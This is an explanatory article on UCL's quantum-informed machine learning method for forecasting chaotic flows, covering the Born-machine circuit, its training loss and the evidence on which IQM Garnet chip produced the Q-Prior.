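# Running UCL's quantum-informed chaos model on IQM's 20-qubit quantum computer and at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre

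## What the UCL model does and why it uses a quantum computer

Quantum-informed machine learning (QIML) is a method for forecasting chaotic systems such as turbulent fluids. A quantum circuit first learns statistics of the system, and researchers then train a classical neural network, which runs on ordinary computers, to respect those statistics. Maida Wang, Xiao Xue, Mingyang Gao and Peter Coveney developed the method at University College London (UCL). *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Predicting Spatiotemporal Chaos with Practical Quantum Advantage* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it on three systems. SciTechDaily reports that the journal *Science Advances* published the paper on 17 April 2026, and lists support from the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich and from IQM, the company that built the quantum chip.

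The quantum chip learned a probability distribution, which the team then used as a fixed reference while training the neural network. Press coverage of the paper raised the question whether a classical computer would need weeks to do the same. A full fluid simulation can take weeks on a classical computer, but that time is unrelated to the chip's share of the work.

### Why long forecasts of chaotic systems fail

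A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, but nobody can forecast it far ahead because small errors grow until the forecast no longer resembles reality. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, traces the discovery of chaos to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who showed around 1890 that three bodies pulling on one another by gravity can move chaotically. To avoid these errors, a forecaster would need to know the bodies' starting positions and speeds with infinite precision.

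An initial forecast error $\delta_0$ grows exponentially on average, reaching roughly $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$, until it is as large as the system's own swings. Here $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and $1/\lambda$ is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Because the growth is exponential, making the starting data a thousand times more precise lengthens the useful forecast by only about seven Lyapunov times.

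The effect appears even when a rule repeatedly replaces a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$. Errors double at each step on average, so two starting values that differ by a millionth follow unrelated paths after about twenty steps.

Turbulent fluids behave like this in thousands of dimensions at once. A full simulation solves the equations of fluid motion step by step, which can be very slow. Xue says in IQM's *Why Practical Quantum Computing Can’t Wait for Fault Tolerance* (2026) that the most accurate simulation of blood flow can take up to 24 hours on the fastest supercomputer, which is useless to a doctor treating a stroke. A learned model offers a shortcut. Its network learns from many pairs of consecutive frames to produce the next frame from the current one. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each predicted frame back in as the next input. A long forecast made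 this way is called a rollout. The UCL team's rollouts ran for 500 steps on one test system and 1,000 on the other two.

The network is trained on true frames, but in a rollout it receives its own output, and the chaos amplifies any errors in it. The forecast then loses track of the real system's path, which no method can prevent for long. It can also drift off the attractor, the set of states on which the real system settles. A predicted flow may smooth out into its time average and stop changing, or develop patterns that no real fluid shows. QIML is an attempt to prevent this drift. *Quantum Statistical Memory Advantage Reveals Predictive Structure in Chaotic Invariant Measures* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, describes the drift as avoidable, unlike the loss of point-by-point accuracy, and adds that point-by-point error scores do not reveal it.

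### What remains predictable

Highfield's *From Turbulence to Treatments* mentions a dripping tap among everyday chaotic systems. At some rates of flow, the gaps between drops become irregular, and nobody can predict how long the thousandth gap will be. But a histogram of a thousand gaps will look nearly the same as a histogram of the next thousand. An invariant measure is this kind of histogram for the whole state of a system. It describes how often the system visits each of its states over a long time.

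"Invariant" has an exact meaning here. Let $T$ be the rule that moves the system one step forward, $A$ any set of states, and $T^{-1}(A)$ the set of states that land in $A$ one step later. A distribution $\mu$ is invariant if

$$\mu(T^{-1}(A)) = \mu(A).$$

The rule $4x(1-x)$ is an example. Over a long run, $x$ spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. It lands below 0.1 only when its previous value was below 0.026 or above 0.974, and it spends about 10% of its time in each of those ranges. Those shares add up to 20%, so the share below 0.1 stays the same from one step to the next. Nearly every starting value leads to the same percentages, including the two whose paths had separated after twenty steps.

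This is why long-run statistics are still a sensible target when individual paths are not. In one of the team's test systems, a Lyapunov time lasts about 500 steps, so a 1,000-step rollout covers about two of them. Wang and colleagues therefore judge the rollout by its statistics and don't expect the path to match. A good rollout reproduces how often each speed occurs and how the energy divides between large and small eddies, but it does not predict where a given eddy will be.

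A fluid's full invariant measure is enormous. A snapshot on a 64 × 64 grid contains 4,096 numbers, and the measure assigns a frequency to every combination of them. The April 2026 model uses a much smaller part of the measure. In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues classify this part as a single-site statistic, which covers the values at individual locations but not how different locations vary together.

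### Qubits, shots and the emulator

The team stored this statistic in a quantum circuit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit has a state

$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle, \qquad |\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are complex numbers called amplitudes. Physicists call such a combination a superposition. A measurement ends it and gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ or 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$. Ten qubits have one amplitude for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible strings of ten bits, and measuring them returns a single string, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude.

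A shot is one run of the circuit, ending in a measurement. Each shot on ten qubits yields only ten bits, so estimating the distribution takes many shots. The UCL team took 20,000 in each round of training, an average of about 20 for each of the 1,024 possible strings. The circuit works more like a loaded die, with one face for each string and a weighting the researchers can adjust, than like the machines Highfield describes to museum readers, which explore many possible solutions at once. The UCL circuit is not searching for a solution.

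Entanglement makes the weighting flexible. If the qubits had separate states, the ten results would be like ten independent coin tosses, each with its own bias, and ten numbers would describe the whole distribution. Operations on pairs of qubits can entangle them. Two entangled qubits may, for example, give 00 half the time and 11 the other half, so each result alone looks like a fair toss but the two always agree. A circuit that combines these operations with rotations by adjustable angles can therefore produce distributions that independent tosses cannot. It is called a Born machine when its measurement results are used as samples from a learned distribution. The name comes from the Born rule, which converts amplitudes into probabilities.

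Real qubits are noisy. Operations are slightly inaccurate, the quantum state decays within tens of microseconds, and the readout sometimes gives the wrong bit. An emulator is a program on an ordinary computer that calculates what a noise-free circuit would do, for instance by storing all the amplitudes and updating them after each operation. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, and each additional qubit doubles that number.

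Ordinary computers can store histograms and ordinary neural networks can learn distributions, but the team uses quantum circuits mainly because they are compact. Its circuits have no more than about 300 adjustable angles and describe distributions over 1,024 to 32,768 outcomes. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that chaotic data may contain long-range dependencies similar to the correlations between entangled qubits, and that classical models need many more parameters to capture them. This hypothesis does not fit well with the follow-up's account of the April model, because a single-site statistic leaves out the dependencies between distant points.

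The UCL model also has the practical advantage of not having to load a large classical dataset into a quantum state. Many quantum algorithms need this step, which is slow and can cancel any gain in speed. The UCL circuit always starts with every qubit at 0, and the fluid data enter only when a classical computer compares them with the circuit's samples.

### From simulation to forecast in three steps

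The work begins with a full simulation on a classical computer, which supplies the data. For the channel flow, the team simulated a fluid on a grid of 1,024 × 192 × 192 points, waited for the turbulence to develop, recorded a two-dimensional cross-section and reduced it to 64 × 64 points. They used 80% of the resulting snapshots for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. QIML therefore still requires a full simulation or comparable measurements to learn from, and any time saved comes afterwards, when the trained network makes forecasts.

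An optimisation program then adjusts the quantum circuit's angles until its shots resemble samples drawn from the data. The team freezes the resulting distribution, which it calls the Q-Prior. Wang tells IQM that this "one-time, offline training" means the quantum computer and the supercomputer don't have to communicate every time.

The last step is to train the classical network, which is by far the largest part of the model, with about 4.5 million parameters. An encoder turns the current frame $u_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, a matrix $K$ moves the list one step forward, $z_{t+1} = Kz_t$, and a decoder turns the new list into the predicted frame $\hat u_{t+1}$. The design follows the Koopman approach, in which a complicated motion becomes linear once one describes it with suitable quantities. Training consists of making the following total as small as possible:

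$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat u_{t+1} - u_{t+1}\|^2 + \|K^\top K - I\|_F^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat q \,\|\, p_\theta) + \lambda_{\mathrm{MMD}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMD}}(\hat q, p_\theta).$$

The opening term is the error of the prediction one step ahead. The term with $K$ pushes the matrix towards one that neither stretches nor shrinks the list, so that repeated steps do not make it explode or die away. The remaining two terms bring in the quantum result. They compare $\hat q$, the distribution that the computer extracts from the predicted frame, with the Q-Prior $p_\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

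$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_x \hat q(x) \log \frac{\hat q(x)}{p_\theta(x)},$$

is zero when the two agree and grows when the network often produces what is rare under the Q-Prior. The team found that this term on its own tended to push the network towards a bland average flow. It therefore added the maximum mean discrepancy, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMD}}$, which compares the averages of many features of the two distributions, and for the channel flow a further term that matches their highest peaks. The weights $\lambda$ come from trial and error.

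Training can thus penalize the network for a frame that is nearly right one step ahead but has the wrong statistics. The Q-Prior contains only frequencies taken from data and no law of motion, so a predicted flow could match those frequencies and still violate the conservation of momentum. IQM writes that the resulting AI "learns physics", which suggests a tighter constraint. The network uses the Q-Prior only in training and afterwards runs on a classical computer alone, although Highfield calls the Q-Prior a "physics cheat sheet" that the AI used to make predictions.

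### The three test systems

The team chose three systems of increasing difficulty. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes one quantity that varies along a line, here at 512 points, and its solution flickers like an advancing flame front. Quanta Magazine (2018) quotes a chaos researcher calling it a test bed for studying turbulence. Two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow is a fluid in a flat box, driven by a force that varies across the box as a sine wave. It follows the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. Turbulent channel flow is three-dimensional turbulence between two walls. A cross-section of this flow has no complete equation of its own, because fluid keeps passing through it from outside. Engineers could use forecasts of the cross-section to feed realistic turbulence into the inlet of a larger simulation.

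The team used quantum hardware only for turbulent channel flow, running on ten qubits of Garnet, a 20-qubit IQM chip. For the other two systems, they trained the circuit on the emulator. Wang and colleagues explain that the need for extreme cold and frequent recalibration makes it hard to train on a real chip across many datasets, so they reserved the chip for the case where their classical models failed. They also trained a 15-qubit circuit for the channel flow on the emulator, which gives a noise-free result to compare with the chip's. The paper's best-known figures, improvements of up to about 17% and 29% over the classical model, come from the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky tests, which did not use a quantum computer.

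## Where the quantum and classical parts ran

The UCL team ran its channel-flow circuit on a Garnet chip through IQM's cloud service and did the classical work on graphics processors (GPUs) at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich. The chip and the GPUs exchanged data, but they could do so from different countries. News coverage can easily give the impression that the quantum computer was also at LRZ. Lab News' *Research claims quantum boost for computer efficiency*, for example, accurately describes a 20-qubit IQM computer "linked to conventional supercomputing resources" at the centre. The locations are also easy to confuse because LRZ has its own 20-qubit IQM quantum computer, and the same UCL group used a larger IQM machine there for a separate project on proteins.

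### Who supplied what

The clearest account is *Better Forecasts and more detailed Models* (2026), an interview with Coveney dated 11 June and published by the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ). He says that the team used LRZ's infrastructure for the classical part and ran the quantum part on IQM hardware "which we accessed via the IQM Resonance cloud platform". Customers use Resonance to rent time on IQM's quantum computers over the internet. Because LRZ published the interview, it would probably have mentioned its own quantum computer if the results had come from there.

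Wang, Xue and Coveney (2025) make the same division in the acknowledgements of *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Chaotic Systems*, an earlier version of the April 2026 paper. They thank IQM for access to quantum processors and LRZ for access to BEAST, a test cluster of GPUs. They used BEAST to train the classical models and run the emulator. The later version repeats these acknowledgements word for word.

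The term "supercomputing resources" overstates what the classical network needed, since the team trained it on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The acknowledgements also list computer time awarded at Oak Ridge and Argonne, two US national laboratories, but don't link it to any particular calculation. The fluid simulation that produced the training data may therefore have run elsewhere.

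The chip and the GPUs had to exchange data only while the circuit was being trained, because the program that adjusted its angles ran on the GPUs. Each round's 20,000 shots, at ten bits each, come to 25 kilobytes, so even a slow internet connection could carry them. According to user documentation from OLCF, the supercomputing facility at Oak Ridge, its users send jobs to Garnet through a web address assigned to the chip, using a personal access key. They can pay as they go or book a time slot, and they can test their code on a mock version with no instruments attached.

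Coveney says the group plans to connect the quantum and classical parts more tightly. He told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) that the group is developing workflows in which quantum and classical processors share one loop for both training and forecasting. He said the natural setting for QIML is a combined machine "of the kind LRZ is now assembling".

### Where the cloud chip stands

IQM (2024) announced at the launch of Resonance on 19 March 2024 that the service would use quantum computers in the company's own data centres in Espoo, Finland, and in Munich. Garnet was available from launch. Data Center Dynamics' *IQM launches quantum cloud service* lists it alongside the six-qubit Deneb, with prices starting at $0.50 per second.

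The chip is probably in Finland, though the evidence is thin. *IQM Garnet*, a page on QPU Status, an unofficial website that tracks quantum computers, gives Finland as the physical location. It also lists Stockholm, but that is the Amazon cloud region that offers access to the chip. IQM advertised the Amazon service to customers in the European Union as "locally hosted hardware", which would also be true of a machine in Munich.

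Even if the cloud machine was in Munich, it would have been in IQM's data centre, not LRZ's. So if Coveney's description covers all the published runs, the Q-Prior did not come from LRZ's quantum computer.

### LRZ has a Garnet too

"The 20-qubit IQM Garnet" could refer to a machine in IQM's cloud or to the one at LRZ, since Garnet is evidently a design with more than one copy. LRZ calls its 20-qubit machine Q-Exa, but *Operating QC hardware in an HPC environment* (Iapichino, 2026), a set of slides from LRZ, identifies it as an "IQM Garnet" and cites the same benchmark paper that the UCL team cites for its chip. The photographs in the UCL paper's supplement don't show which machine the team used either, since they are captioned "representative images".

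Q-Exa came out of a project that LRZ ran with IQM and two other companies, HQS and Eviden. The project aimed to have a quantum and a classical computer work on one job in the same building. IQM's *Germany launches its first hybrid quantum computer at Leibniz Supercomputing Centre* announced on 18 June 2024 that the machine was part of SuperMUC-NG, LRZ's supercomputer, and gave the German research ministry's funding as more than 40 million euros. According to Iapichino, Q-Exa ran the first such hybrid job in a data centre. Munich Quantum Valley's *Leibniz Supercomputing Centre hosts Germany's first hybrid quantum computer* adds that LRZ would soon open the machine to researchers. The UCL team could therefore have had access well before its first results appeared in July 2025.

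There is some reason to think it did. IQM writes that the IQM device at LRZ "encountered problems at certain points during the work" and that the team was able to switch to the cloud service and carry on. This suggests that the team had been using the device or planned to. IQM does not name the device. For the results that appeared in July 2025, it was most likely Q-Exa, because LRZ's larger IQM machine had not yet opened.

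This account is compatible with Coveney's, but it allows for a larger role for LRZ's machine. The team may have made early trials on Q-Exa and then collected all the published data in the cloud, or it may have gone back and forth. IQM says that the paper rests on results from Garnet, which would be true in both cases. Wang and colleagues write that they "mainly" used Garnet. That wording at least allows for their trials on Sirius, another IQM chip, which they rejected, but it doesn't show which Garnet they used.

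Coveney's statement deserves the most weight because he led the group, was answering a question about the hardware, and named the cloud service without qualification. The published Q-Prior most likely came from the cloud chip, though LRZ's machine may have contributed trials. Ruling out any contribution from Q-Exa would require the records of the individual jobs.

### The hardware results date from 2025

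The team finished its hardware experiment at least nine months before the paper appeared in April 2026. The July 2025 preprint by Wang, Xue and Coveney already contains the result from the chip. It shows the simulated channel flow beside three forecasts, one from the classical network alone, one with a Q-Prior from the emulator and one with a Q-Prior from IQM's hardware. It also names Garnet and gives the same numbers of active qubits and shots as the later version.

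Before publication, Mingyang Gao joined as an author and ran the classical machine-learning models that the paper uses for comparison. The team also added the words "practical quantum advantage" to the title. In the earlier version, the authors said that the Q-Prior improved the forecasts "even without achieving full quantum advantage".

The statements about the cloud and the trouble at LRZ come from June 2026, about a year after the experiment. This matters for the location because LRZ had a second IQM quantum computer by then, and the UCL group was using it.

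### Euro-Q-Exa and the protein simulation

The newer machine, Euro-Q-Exa, has 54 qubits on an IQM chip called Emerald. EuroHPC JU (2026), the European Union's joint undertaking for supercomputing, reported its inauguration in February 2026 and describes LRZ as its host and operator. According to Iapichino, test users arrived in March 2026, regular operation is expected in July or August, and a 150-qubit system is due at the end of the year. LRZ offered users the older Q-Exa until they could access Euro-Q-Exa. Because Euro-Q-Exa opened after the July 2025 preprint, it cannot have produced any of the preprint's hardware results.

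The UCL group used Euro-Q-Exa to study a G-protein-coupled receptor, a protein in the cell membrane that passes signals into the cell. The group wanted to follow a reaction in which the receptor cuts its own chain in two. According to Highfield, the simulation contained 1,173,254 atoms, most of them in the surrounding membrane and water, and used three layers of calculation.

In the outermost layer, GPUs treat the atoms as balls on springs that obey Newton's laws. A patch of 175 atoms around the cut gets a more careful treatment, with a standard approximation for the behaviour of electrons. The quantum computer deals only with the innermost part, 26 electrons that can occupy 26 orbitals. Each orbital has room for two electrons with opposite spins, and the calculation needs one qubit for each place, 52 in all. With 13 electrons of each spin, the number of possible arrangements is

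$$\binom{26}{13}^2 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{14},$$

or about 100 trillion. The chip produces samples that point to the arrangements that matter most, and classical computers then calculate the energy from them. Coveney tells the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that the samples contained more than a million arrangements, and that processing them took up to 1,200 GPUs and about an hour.

The chaos model and the protein project both pass samples from an IQM chip to GPUs. Each string of bits describes the statistics of a fluid in the chaos model, but which places the electrons occupy in the protein project.

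| | Chaos model (QIML) | Protein simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer | Garnet, 20 qubits | Euro-Q-Exa, 54 qubits |
| Qubits needed | 10 | 52 |
| Location | IQM's cloud, probably Finland | LRZ |
| Use of the samples | A fixed reference for training a neural network | Selecting electron arrangements for an energy calculation |
| First public results | July 2025 | March 2026 |

The two projects are easy to confuse. The team trained its chaos model on the BEAST cluster, and LRZ later connected Euro-Q-Exa to the same cluster. UCL and its partners also announced the protein work, at an Nvidia conference on 16 March 2026, only a month before the chaos paper came out. They posted a preprint of the protein work on 16 October. Highfield covers both projects in *From Turbulence to Treatments*, where he says the protein calculation ran on Euro-Q-Exa at LRZ but describes the chaos model's computer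 only as a 20-qubit IQM machine.

The protein work did run a UCL calculation on a quantum computer at LRZ, but it offers no support for the chaos model's claims. Coveney says the protein results were very close to those the group obtained without the quantum computer, and Highfield reports no obvious advantage from using one. The chaos model's ten-qubit circuit would fit on Euro-Q-Exa, but the protein calculation needs 52 qubits and could not run on Garnet.

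## What the quantum processor calculated

In each round of training for the channel flow, the Garnet chip ran a short ten-qubit circuit 20,000 times, returning a ten-bit string each time. It did not solve the equations of fluid motion or make forecasts. A classical computer compared the strings with data from the fluid simulation and slightly adjusted the circuit's settings for the next round. After the last round, the team kept the distribution of the strings as the Q-Prior.

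### The circuit

Every run starts with all the qubits at 0. The chip then applies several layers of gates, the elementary operations of a quantum computer. In *Quantum-informed machine learning for the prediction of chaotic dynamical systems*, the preprint of the April 2026 paper, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) build each layer from two kinds of gate.

The first kind rotates a single qubit. Each qubit goes through three rotations per layer, $R_y$, $R_z$ and $R_x$, named after the axes of the sphere on which physicists picture a qubit's state. Each rotation has its own angle, and training changes nothing except these angles. An $R_y$ rotation by an angle $\theta$ takes a qubit from 0 to

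$$R_y(\theta)|0\rangle = \cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|0\rangle + \sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|1\rangle,$$

so a measurement would give 1 with probability $\sin^2(\theta/2)$. That is never at 0°, half the time at 90° and always at 180°. An $R_z$ rotation changes only the phases of the amplitudes. An immediate measurement would not reveal the change, but it affects what later rotations do.

The second kind is the controlled-Z gate, which acts on two neighbouring qubits. It reverses the sign of the amplitude for 11 and leaves those for 00, 01 and 10 unchanged. A probability is the squared size of an amplitude, so reversing a sign does not change it. The gate affects the results only because the rotations in the next layer add and subtract amplitudes, and a reversed sign turns an addition into a subtraction. This is how the results for different qubits become correlated. One round of controlled-Z gates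 in the circuit has no effect on the results. It is the last round if the gates come at the end of each layer, because the measurement follows immediately, or the first round if they come at the start, because the qubits are then all 0.

After the last layer, the chip measures every qubit and gets a string of bits. The Born rule gives the probability of each string:

$$p_\theta(x) = \left|\langle x|U(\theta)|0\rangle\right|^2.$$

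Here $x$ is one particular string, such as 0110100011, $|0\rangle$ is the starting state with all the qubits at 0, and $\theta$ is the full list of angles. The matrix $U(\theta)$ represents the complete circuit and turns the starting amplitudes into the final ones. For ten qubits it is 1,024 by 1,024. Putting $\langle x|$ in front picks out the final amplitude of $x$, and squaring the size of that amplitude gives the probability of getting $x$. The chip produces strings rather than evaluating this formula, and over many runs each string turns up about as often as its probability implies, apart from errors caused by noise.

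### Counting the angles

The number of adjustable angles is the number of qubits times the number of layers times three rotations.

| Test system | Qubits × layers × rotations | Angles | Where the circuit ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation | 10 × 4 × 3 | 120 | Emulator |
| Kolmogorov flow | 10 × 6 × 3 | 180 | Emulator |
| Turbulent channel flow | 10 × 8 × 3 | 240 | Garnet |

Wang and colleagues state the number of layers for the first two circuits but not for the one on Garnet. For that circuit they give ten qubits and about 240 angles, which implies eight layers, the top of the range they report. If the ten qubits form a chain, each layer also has nine controlled-Z gates, or 72 in all. Adding these to the roughly 240 rotations gives a total close to the 300 gates they mention.

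The paper's main text mentions only $R_x$ rotations, while the supplement lists all three. One rotation per qubit would give an eight-layer circuit only 80 angles, so only the supplement's version fits the totals. For the 15-qubit circuit that the researchers trained on the emulator, they give 240 angles in some places and about 300 in another. Neither number matches the 270 that the formula gives for the six layers they report.

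The angles are also not fully independent. Two numbers are enough to describe any state of a single qubit, so one of each qubit's three rotations in the first layer is redundant.

### The target and the loss

In the simplest reading of the method, the circuit is trained to reproduce a normalised histogram of simulated velocities. The team divides the range of simulated speeds into bins, counts how many values fall into each bin, and divides the counts by their total. Ten qubits allow 1,024 bins, one for each ten-bit string.

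Shuffling all the snapshots from the simulation would leave this target unchanged, which is why the Q-Prior contains no law of motion.

Training also requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the circuit's output is from the target. Liu and Wang (2018), in *Differentiable Learning of Quantum Circuit Born Machine*, describe why this is awkward for a quantum circuit. Sampling from it is easy, but it doesn't supply the probability of the sample it has just produced, which many training methods need. They trained their circuits with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can be calculated from two sets of samples alone. The UCL team does the same, with the loss

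$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMD}} = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)}.$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two different samples drawn from the simulation data, $b$ and $b'$ are two different strings from the circuit, and a bar means the average over all such pairs. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two samples are. The first two terms are the average similarity within the data and within the circuit's strings, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between a data sample and a string. If both sets come from the same distribution, a pair with one member from each set is on average as similar as a pair from the same set, so the terms cancel. With a limited number of samples, the result fluctuates around zero and can be slightly negative.

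A common choice of kernel is a bell curve, or an average of several with different widths. *Are Quantum Circuits Better than Neural Networks at Learning Multi-dimensional Discrete Data?* (2022) gives it as

$$k(x,y) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-y|^2}{2\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $c$ is the number of curves and the $\sigma_i$ set their widths. Identical samples score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. A wide curve shows whether the circuit's samples are in roughly the right region, and a narrow one picks up errors in the fine detail. Because the kernel gives partial credit for near misses, placing a sample in bin 501 when it belongs in bin 500 costs much less than placing it in bin 900.

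Wang and colleagues specify only that their kernel is "characteristic", which means that the loss, calculated from the full distributions, is zero only if those distributions are identical. They may have used other measures besides the MMD. They write in the supplement that they compared the circuit's histograms with the data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a term for the highest peaks. Both are also used to train the forecasting network.

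### A two-qubit example

A two-qubit example can show the whole procedure. Suppose the four strings represent four speed bins, from 00 (slowest) to 11 (fastest), and the simulated speeds fall into them 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the time.

A small circuit is enough for this target. It rotates the first qubit by $R_y(\alpha)$ and the second by $R_y(\beta)$, applies a controlled-Z gate, and then rotates the second qubit again by $R_y(\gamma)$. When the first qubit is 0, the two rotations of the second qubit simply add up to $\gamma+\beta$. When the first qubit is 1, the reversed sign turns the total into $\gamma-\beta$. The Born rule then gives

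$$\begin{aligned}
p(00) &= \cos^2\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\cos^2\tfrac{\gamma+\beta}{2}, & p(01) &= \cos^2\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\sin^2\tfrac{\gamma+\beta}{2},\\
p(10) &= \sin^2\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\cos^2\tfrac{\gamma-\beta}{2}, & p(11) &= \sin^2\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\sin^2\tfrac{\gamma-\beta}{2}.
\end{aligned}$$

Training normally starts from random angles, but this example starts from $\alpha=\beta=90°$ and $\gamma=0°$ to keep the numbers simple. Each of the four strings then has a probability of 0.25, which is 0.15 too high for each outer bin and 0.15 too low for each middle bin.

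To calculate the loss, take a single bell curve with $\sigma=1$ and measure distance in bins. Two samples in the same bin have a similarity of 1, neighbours 0.607, bins two apart 0.135 and bins three apart 0.011. With the exact probabilities $p$ and the target $q$ in place of finite samples, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMD}} = \sum_{x,y}\bigl(p(x)-q(x)\bigr)\,k(x,y)\,\bigl(p(y)-q(y)\bigr),$$

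which comes to 0.0510 for the starting angles. Raising $\gamma$ to 30° moves probability from the outer bins to the middle ones. Every difference shrinks to a sixth of its former size, so the loss falls to a thirty-sixth.

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | |
| $\gamma = 0°$ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.0510 |
| $\gamma = 30°$ | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.0014 |
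| $\gamma \approx 36.9°$ | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0 |

An optimisation program has to determine whether to raise or lower $\gamma$. *The Born Supremacy* (2019) gives a rule that requires only running the circuit again with the angle shifted a quarter turn up and then a quarter turn down. In the example, the upward shift gives probabilities of 0%, 50%, 50% and 0%, and the downward shift gives 50%, 0%, 0% and 50%. Subtracting each downward value from the matching upward value and halving the result gives the exact rate at which that probability changes per radian of $\gamma$. The probabilities of the two middle bins rise with $\gamma$, as the target requires, so the program raises the angle. For a circuit with 240 angles, finding every slope once takes 480 extra circuits. Some optimisation programs avoid this by using only the loss, and the UCL team also tried one of them, COBYLA.

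The circuit needs the controlled-Z gate even for this simple, hump-shaped histogram. In the target, the second bit is usually 1 when the first is 0, and usually 0 when the first is 1. Without the gate, the second bit would have the same odds in both cases, so no choice of angles could reproduce the hump. This correlation is between two digits of a bin number, not between two places in the fluid.

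The example uses three angles to set three independent probabilities (the fourth follows because they add up to 100%), so it needs as many numbers as listing the probabilities directly. The circuit on Garnet has only 240 angles for 1,023 independent probabilities. It can't match every possible histogram, so the Q-Prior is an approximation even without noise.

### What the classical computer did

In each training round, the chip prepared the qubits, applied the gates and measured the qubits. The classical computer drew the samples from the simulation data, corrected the chip's results for readout errors, calculated the loss and chose the new angles. Wang and colleagues write that these classical steps were "synchronised with the quantum hardware at each iteration".

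Each updated circuit needed only 240 new angles, and the simulation influenced the chip through nothing else.

IQM presents QIML as an alternative to "routing data back and forth between quantum and classical systems", with the quantum processor used "exactly once". "Once" refers to the Q-Prior's whole training run, in which the team repeatedly sent angles to the processor and got strings back. Only the forecasting network avoided this exchange, because the team trained it after freezing the Q-Prior.

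In the supplement, Wang and colleagues describe the quantum and classical computations as a "tightly coupled feedback loop". That fits the training of the Q-Prior, where each set of samples determines the next set of angles, but the influence between the Q-Prior and the forecasting network runs in only one direction.

### What a bit string stands for

The meaning of the circuit's strings depends on how the data is encoded in bits. In a tutorial from PennyLane, a software library that the UCL team used for its emulator, a Born machine learns black-and-white images of 3 × 3 pixels. Each of its nine qubits stands for one pixel, so a string represents a whole picture, and a correlation between two qubits is a correlation between two pixels. In the UCL circuit, the ten bits together form a single number from 0 to 1,023. Wang and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of what that number represents.

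In the main text, each string corresponds to one point on the simulation grid, and its probability should match the fluid's speed at that point as a share of the total over all points. The supplement also gives this account, but in another passage each string corresponds to a range of speeds. There, Wang and colleagues write that they made the targets by sorting velocities "into one-dimensional histograms" with between 1,024 and 32,768 bins.

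A fluid with only two points shows why this matters. Suppose the speed at the left point is always 2, while the speed at the right point alternates between 1 and 3. Both points have an average speed of 2, so a map of average speeds gives each point 50%. A histogram of all the speeds gives 25% for speed 1, 50% for speed 2 and 25% for speed 3. The fluctuation at the right point is missing from the map, and the histogram doesn't show where each speed occurs.

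If the strings are points in space, the Q-Prior of the channel flow would record that the fluid moves fast in the middle and slowly near the walls, but not how strongly the speed varies at any point. A flow frozen at its average speeds would match this Q-Prior perfectly, even though freezing into an average is one of the failures that QIML should prevent. Doubling the speed everywhere would also leave the Q-Prior unchanged, because the normalisation removes the overall scale.

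If the strings are speed bins, the Q-Prior would record how common slow, medium and fast fluid is, including the rare extremes. A network that smoothed the flow into its average would lose those extremes, and comparing its output with the Q-Prior would reveal the loss. But rearranging pieces of a realistic frame at random would not change the histogram, so the comparison would miss that error. It would also miss a flow that froze on a realistic frame.

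In both cases the Q-Prior leaves out how the speeds at two places vary together. The supplement's suggestion that entanglement lets the circuit encode "multi-point velocity correlations" is therefore inconsistent with both accounts. To store such correlations, a string has to describe several places at once. Wang and colleagues do this in their follow-up by giving each place its own group of qubits. Ten qubits can describe two places, with five qubits and 32 speed bins for each.

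Most of the evidence favours speed bins. The follow-up labels the April model single-site, which implies that all the model's qubits describe the bins for one place. Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that the circuit reproduces the "invariant velocity distribution". For a classical comparison, the team trained an ordinary neural network to generate single speeds, and Wang and colleagues write that this network had the same target quantity as the quantum circuit.

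The grid sizes are further evidence for this, because none of them allows exactly one string per point. A ten-qubit circuit has 1,024 strings, but a frame of the channel flow has 64 × 64 = 4,096 points, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky data have 512 points, or 128 after thinning. The channel's original cross-section has 192 × 192 = 36,864 points, more than even the 32,768 strings of fifteen qubits. However, Wang and colleagues write that the number of strings matches their "coarsest flow field", so they may have reduced some fields further, for instance to 32 × 32 points.

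The README file in the team's public GitHub repository, UCL-CCS/QIML, lists a Q-Prior file for each test system. The names of the files for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow contain "pdf", the usual abbreviation for probability density function and the paper's label for its velocity histograms. This supports the speed-bin interpretation. However, the script that trains the channel-flow Q-Prior reads a file called "reduced_data.npy", which could be a field on a coarser grid.

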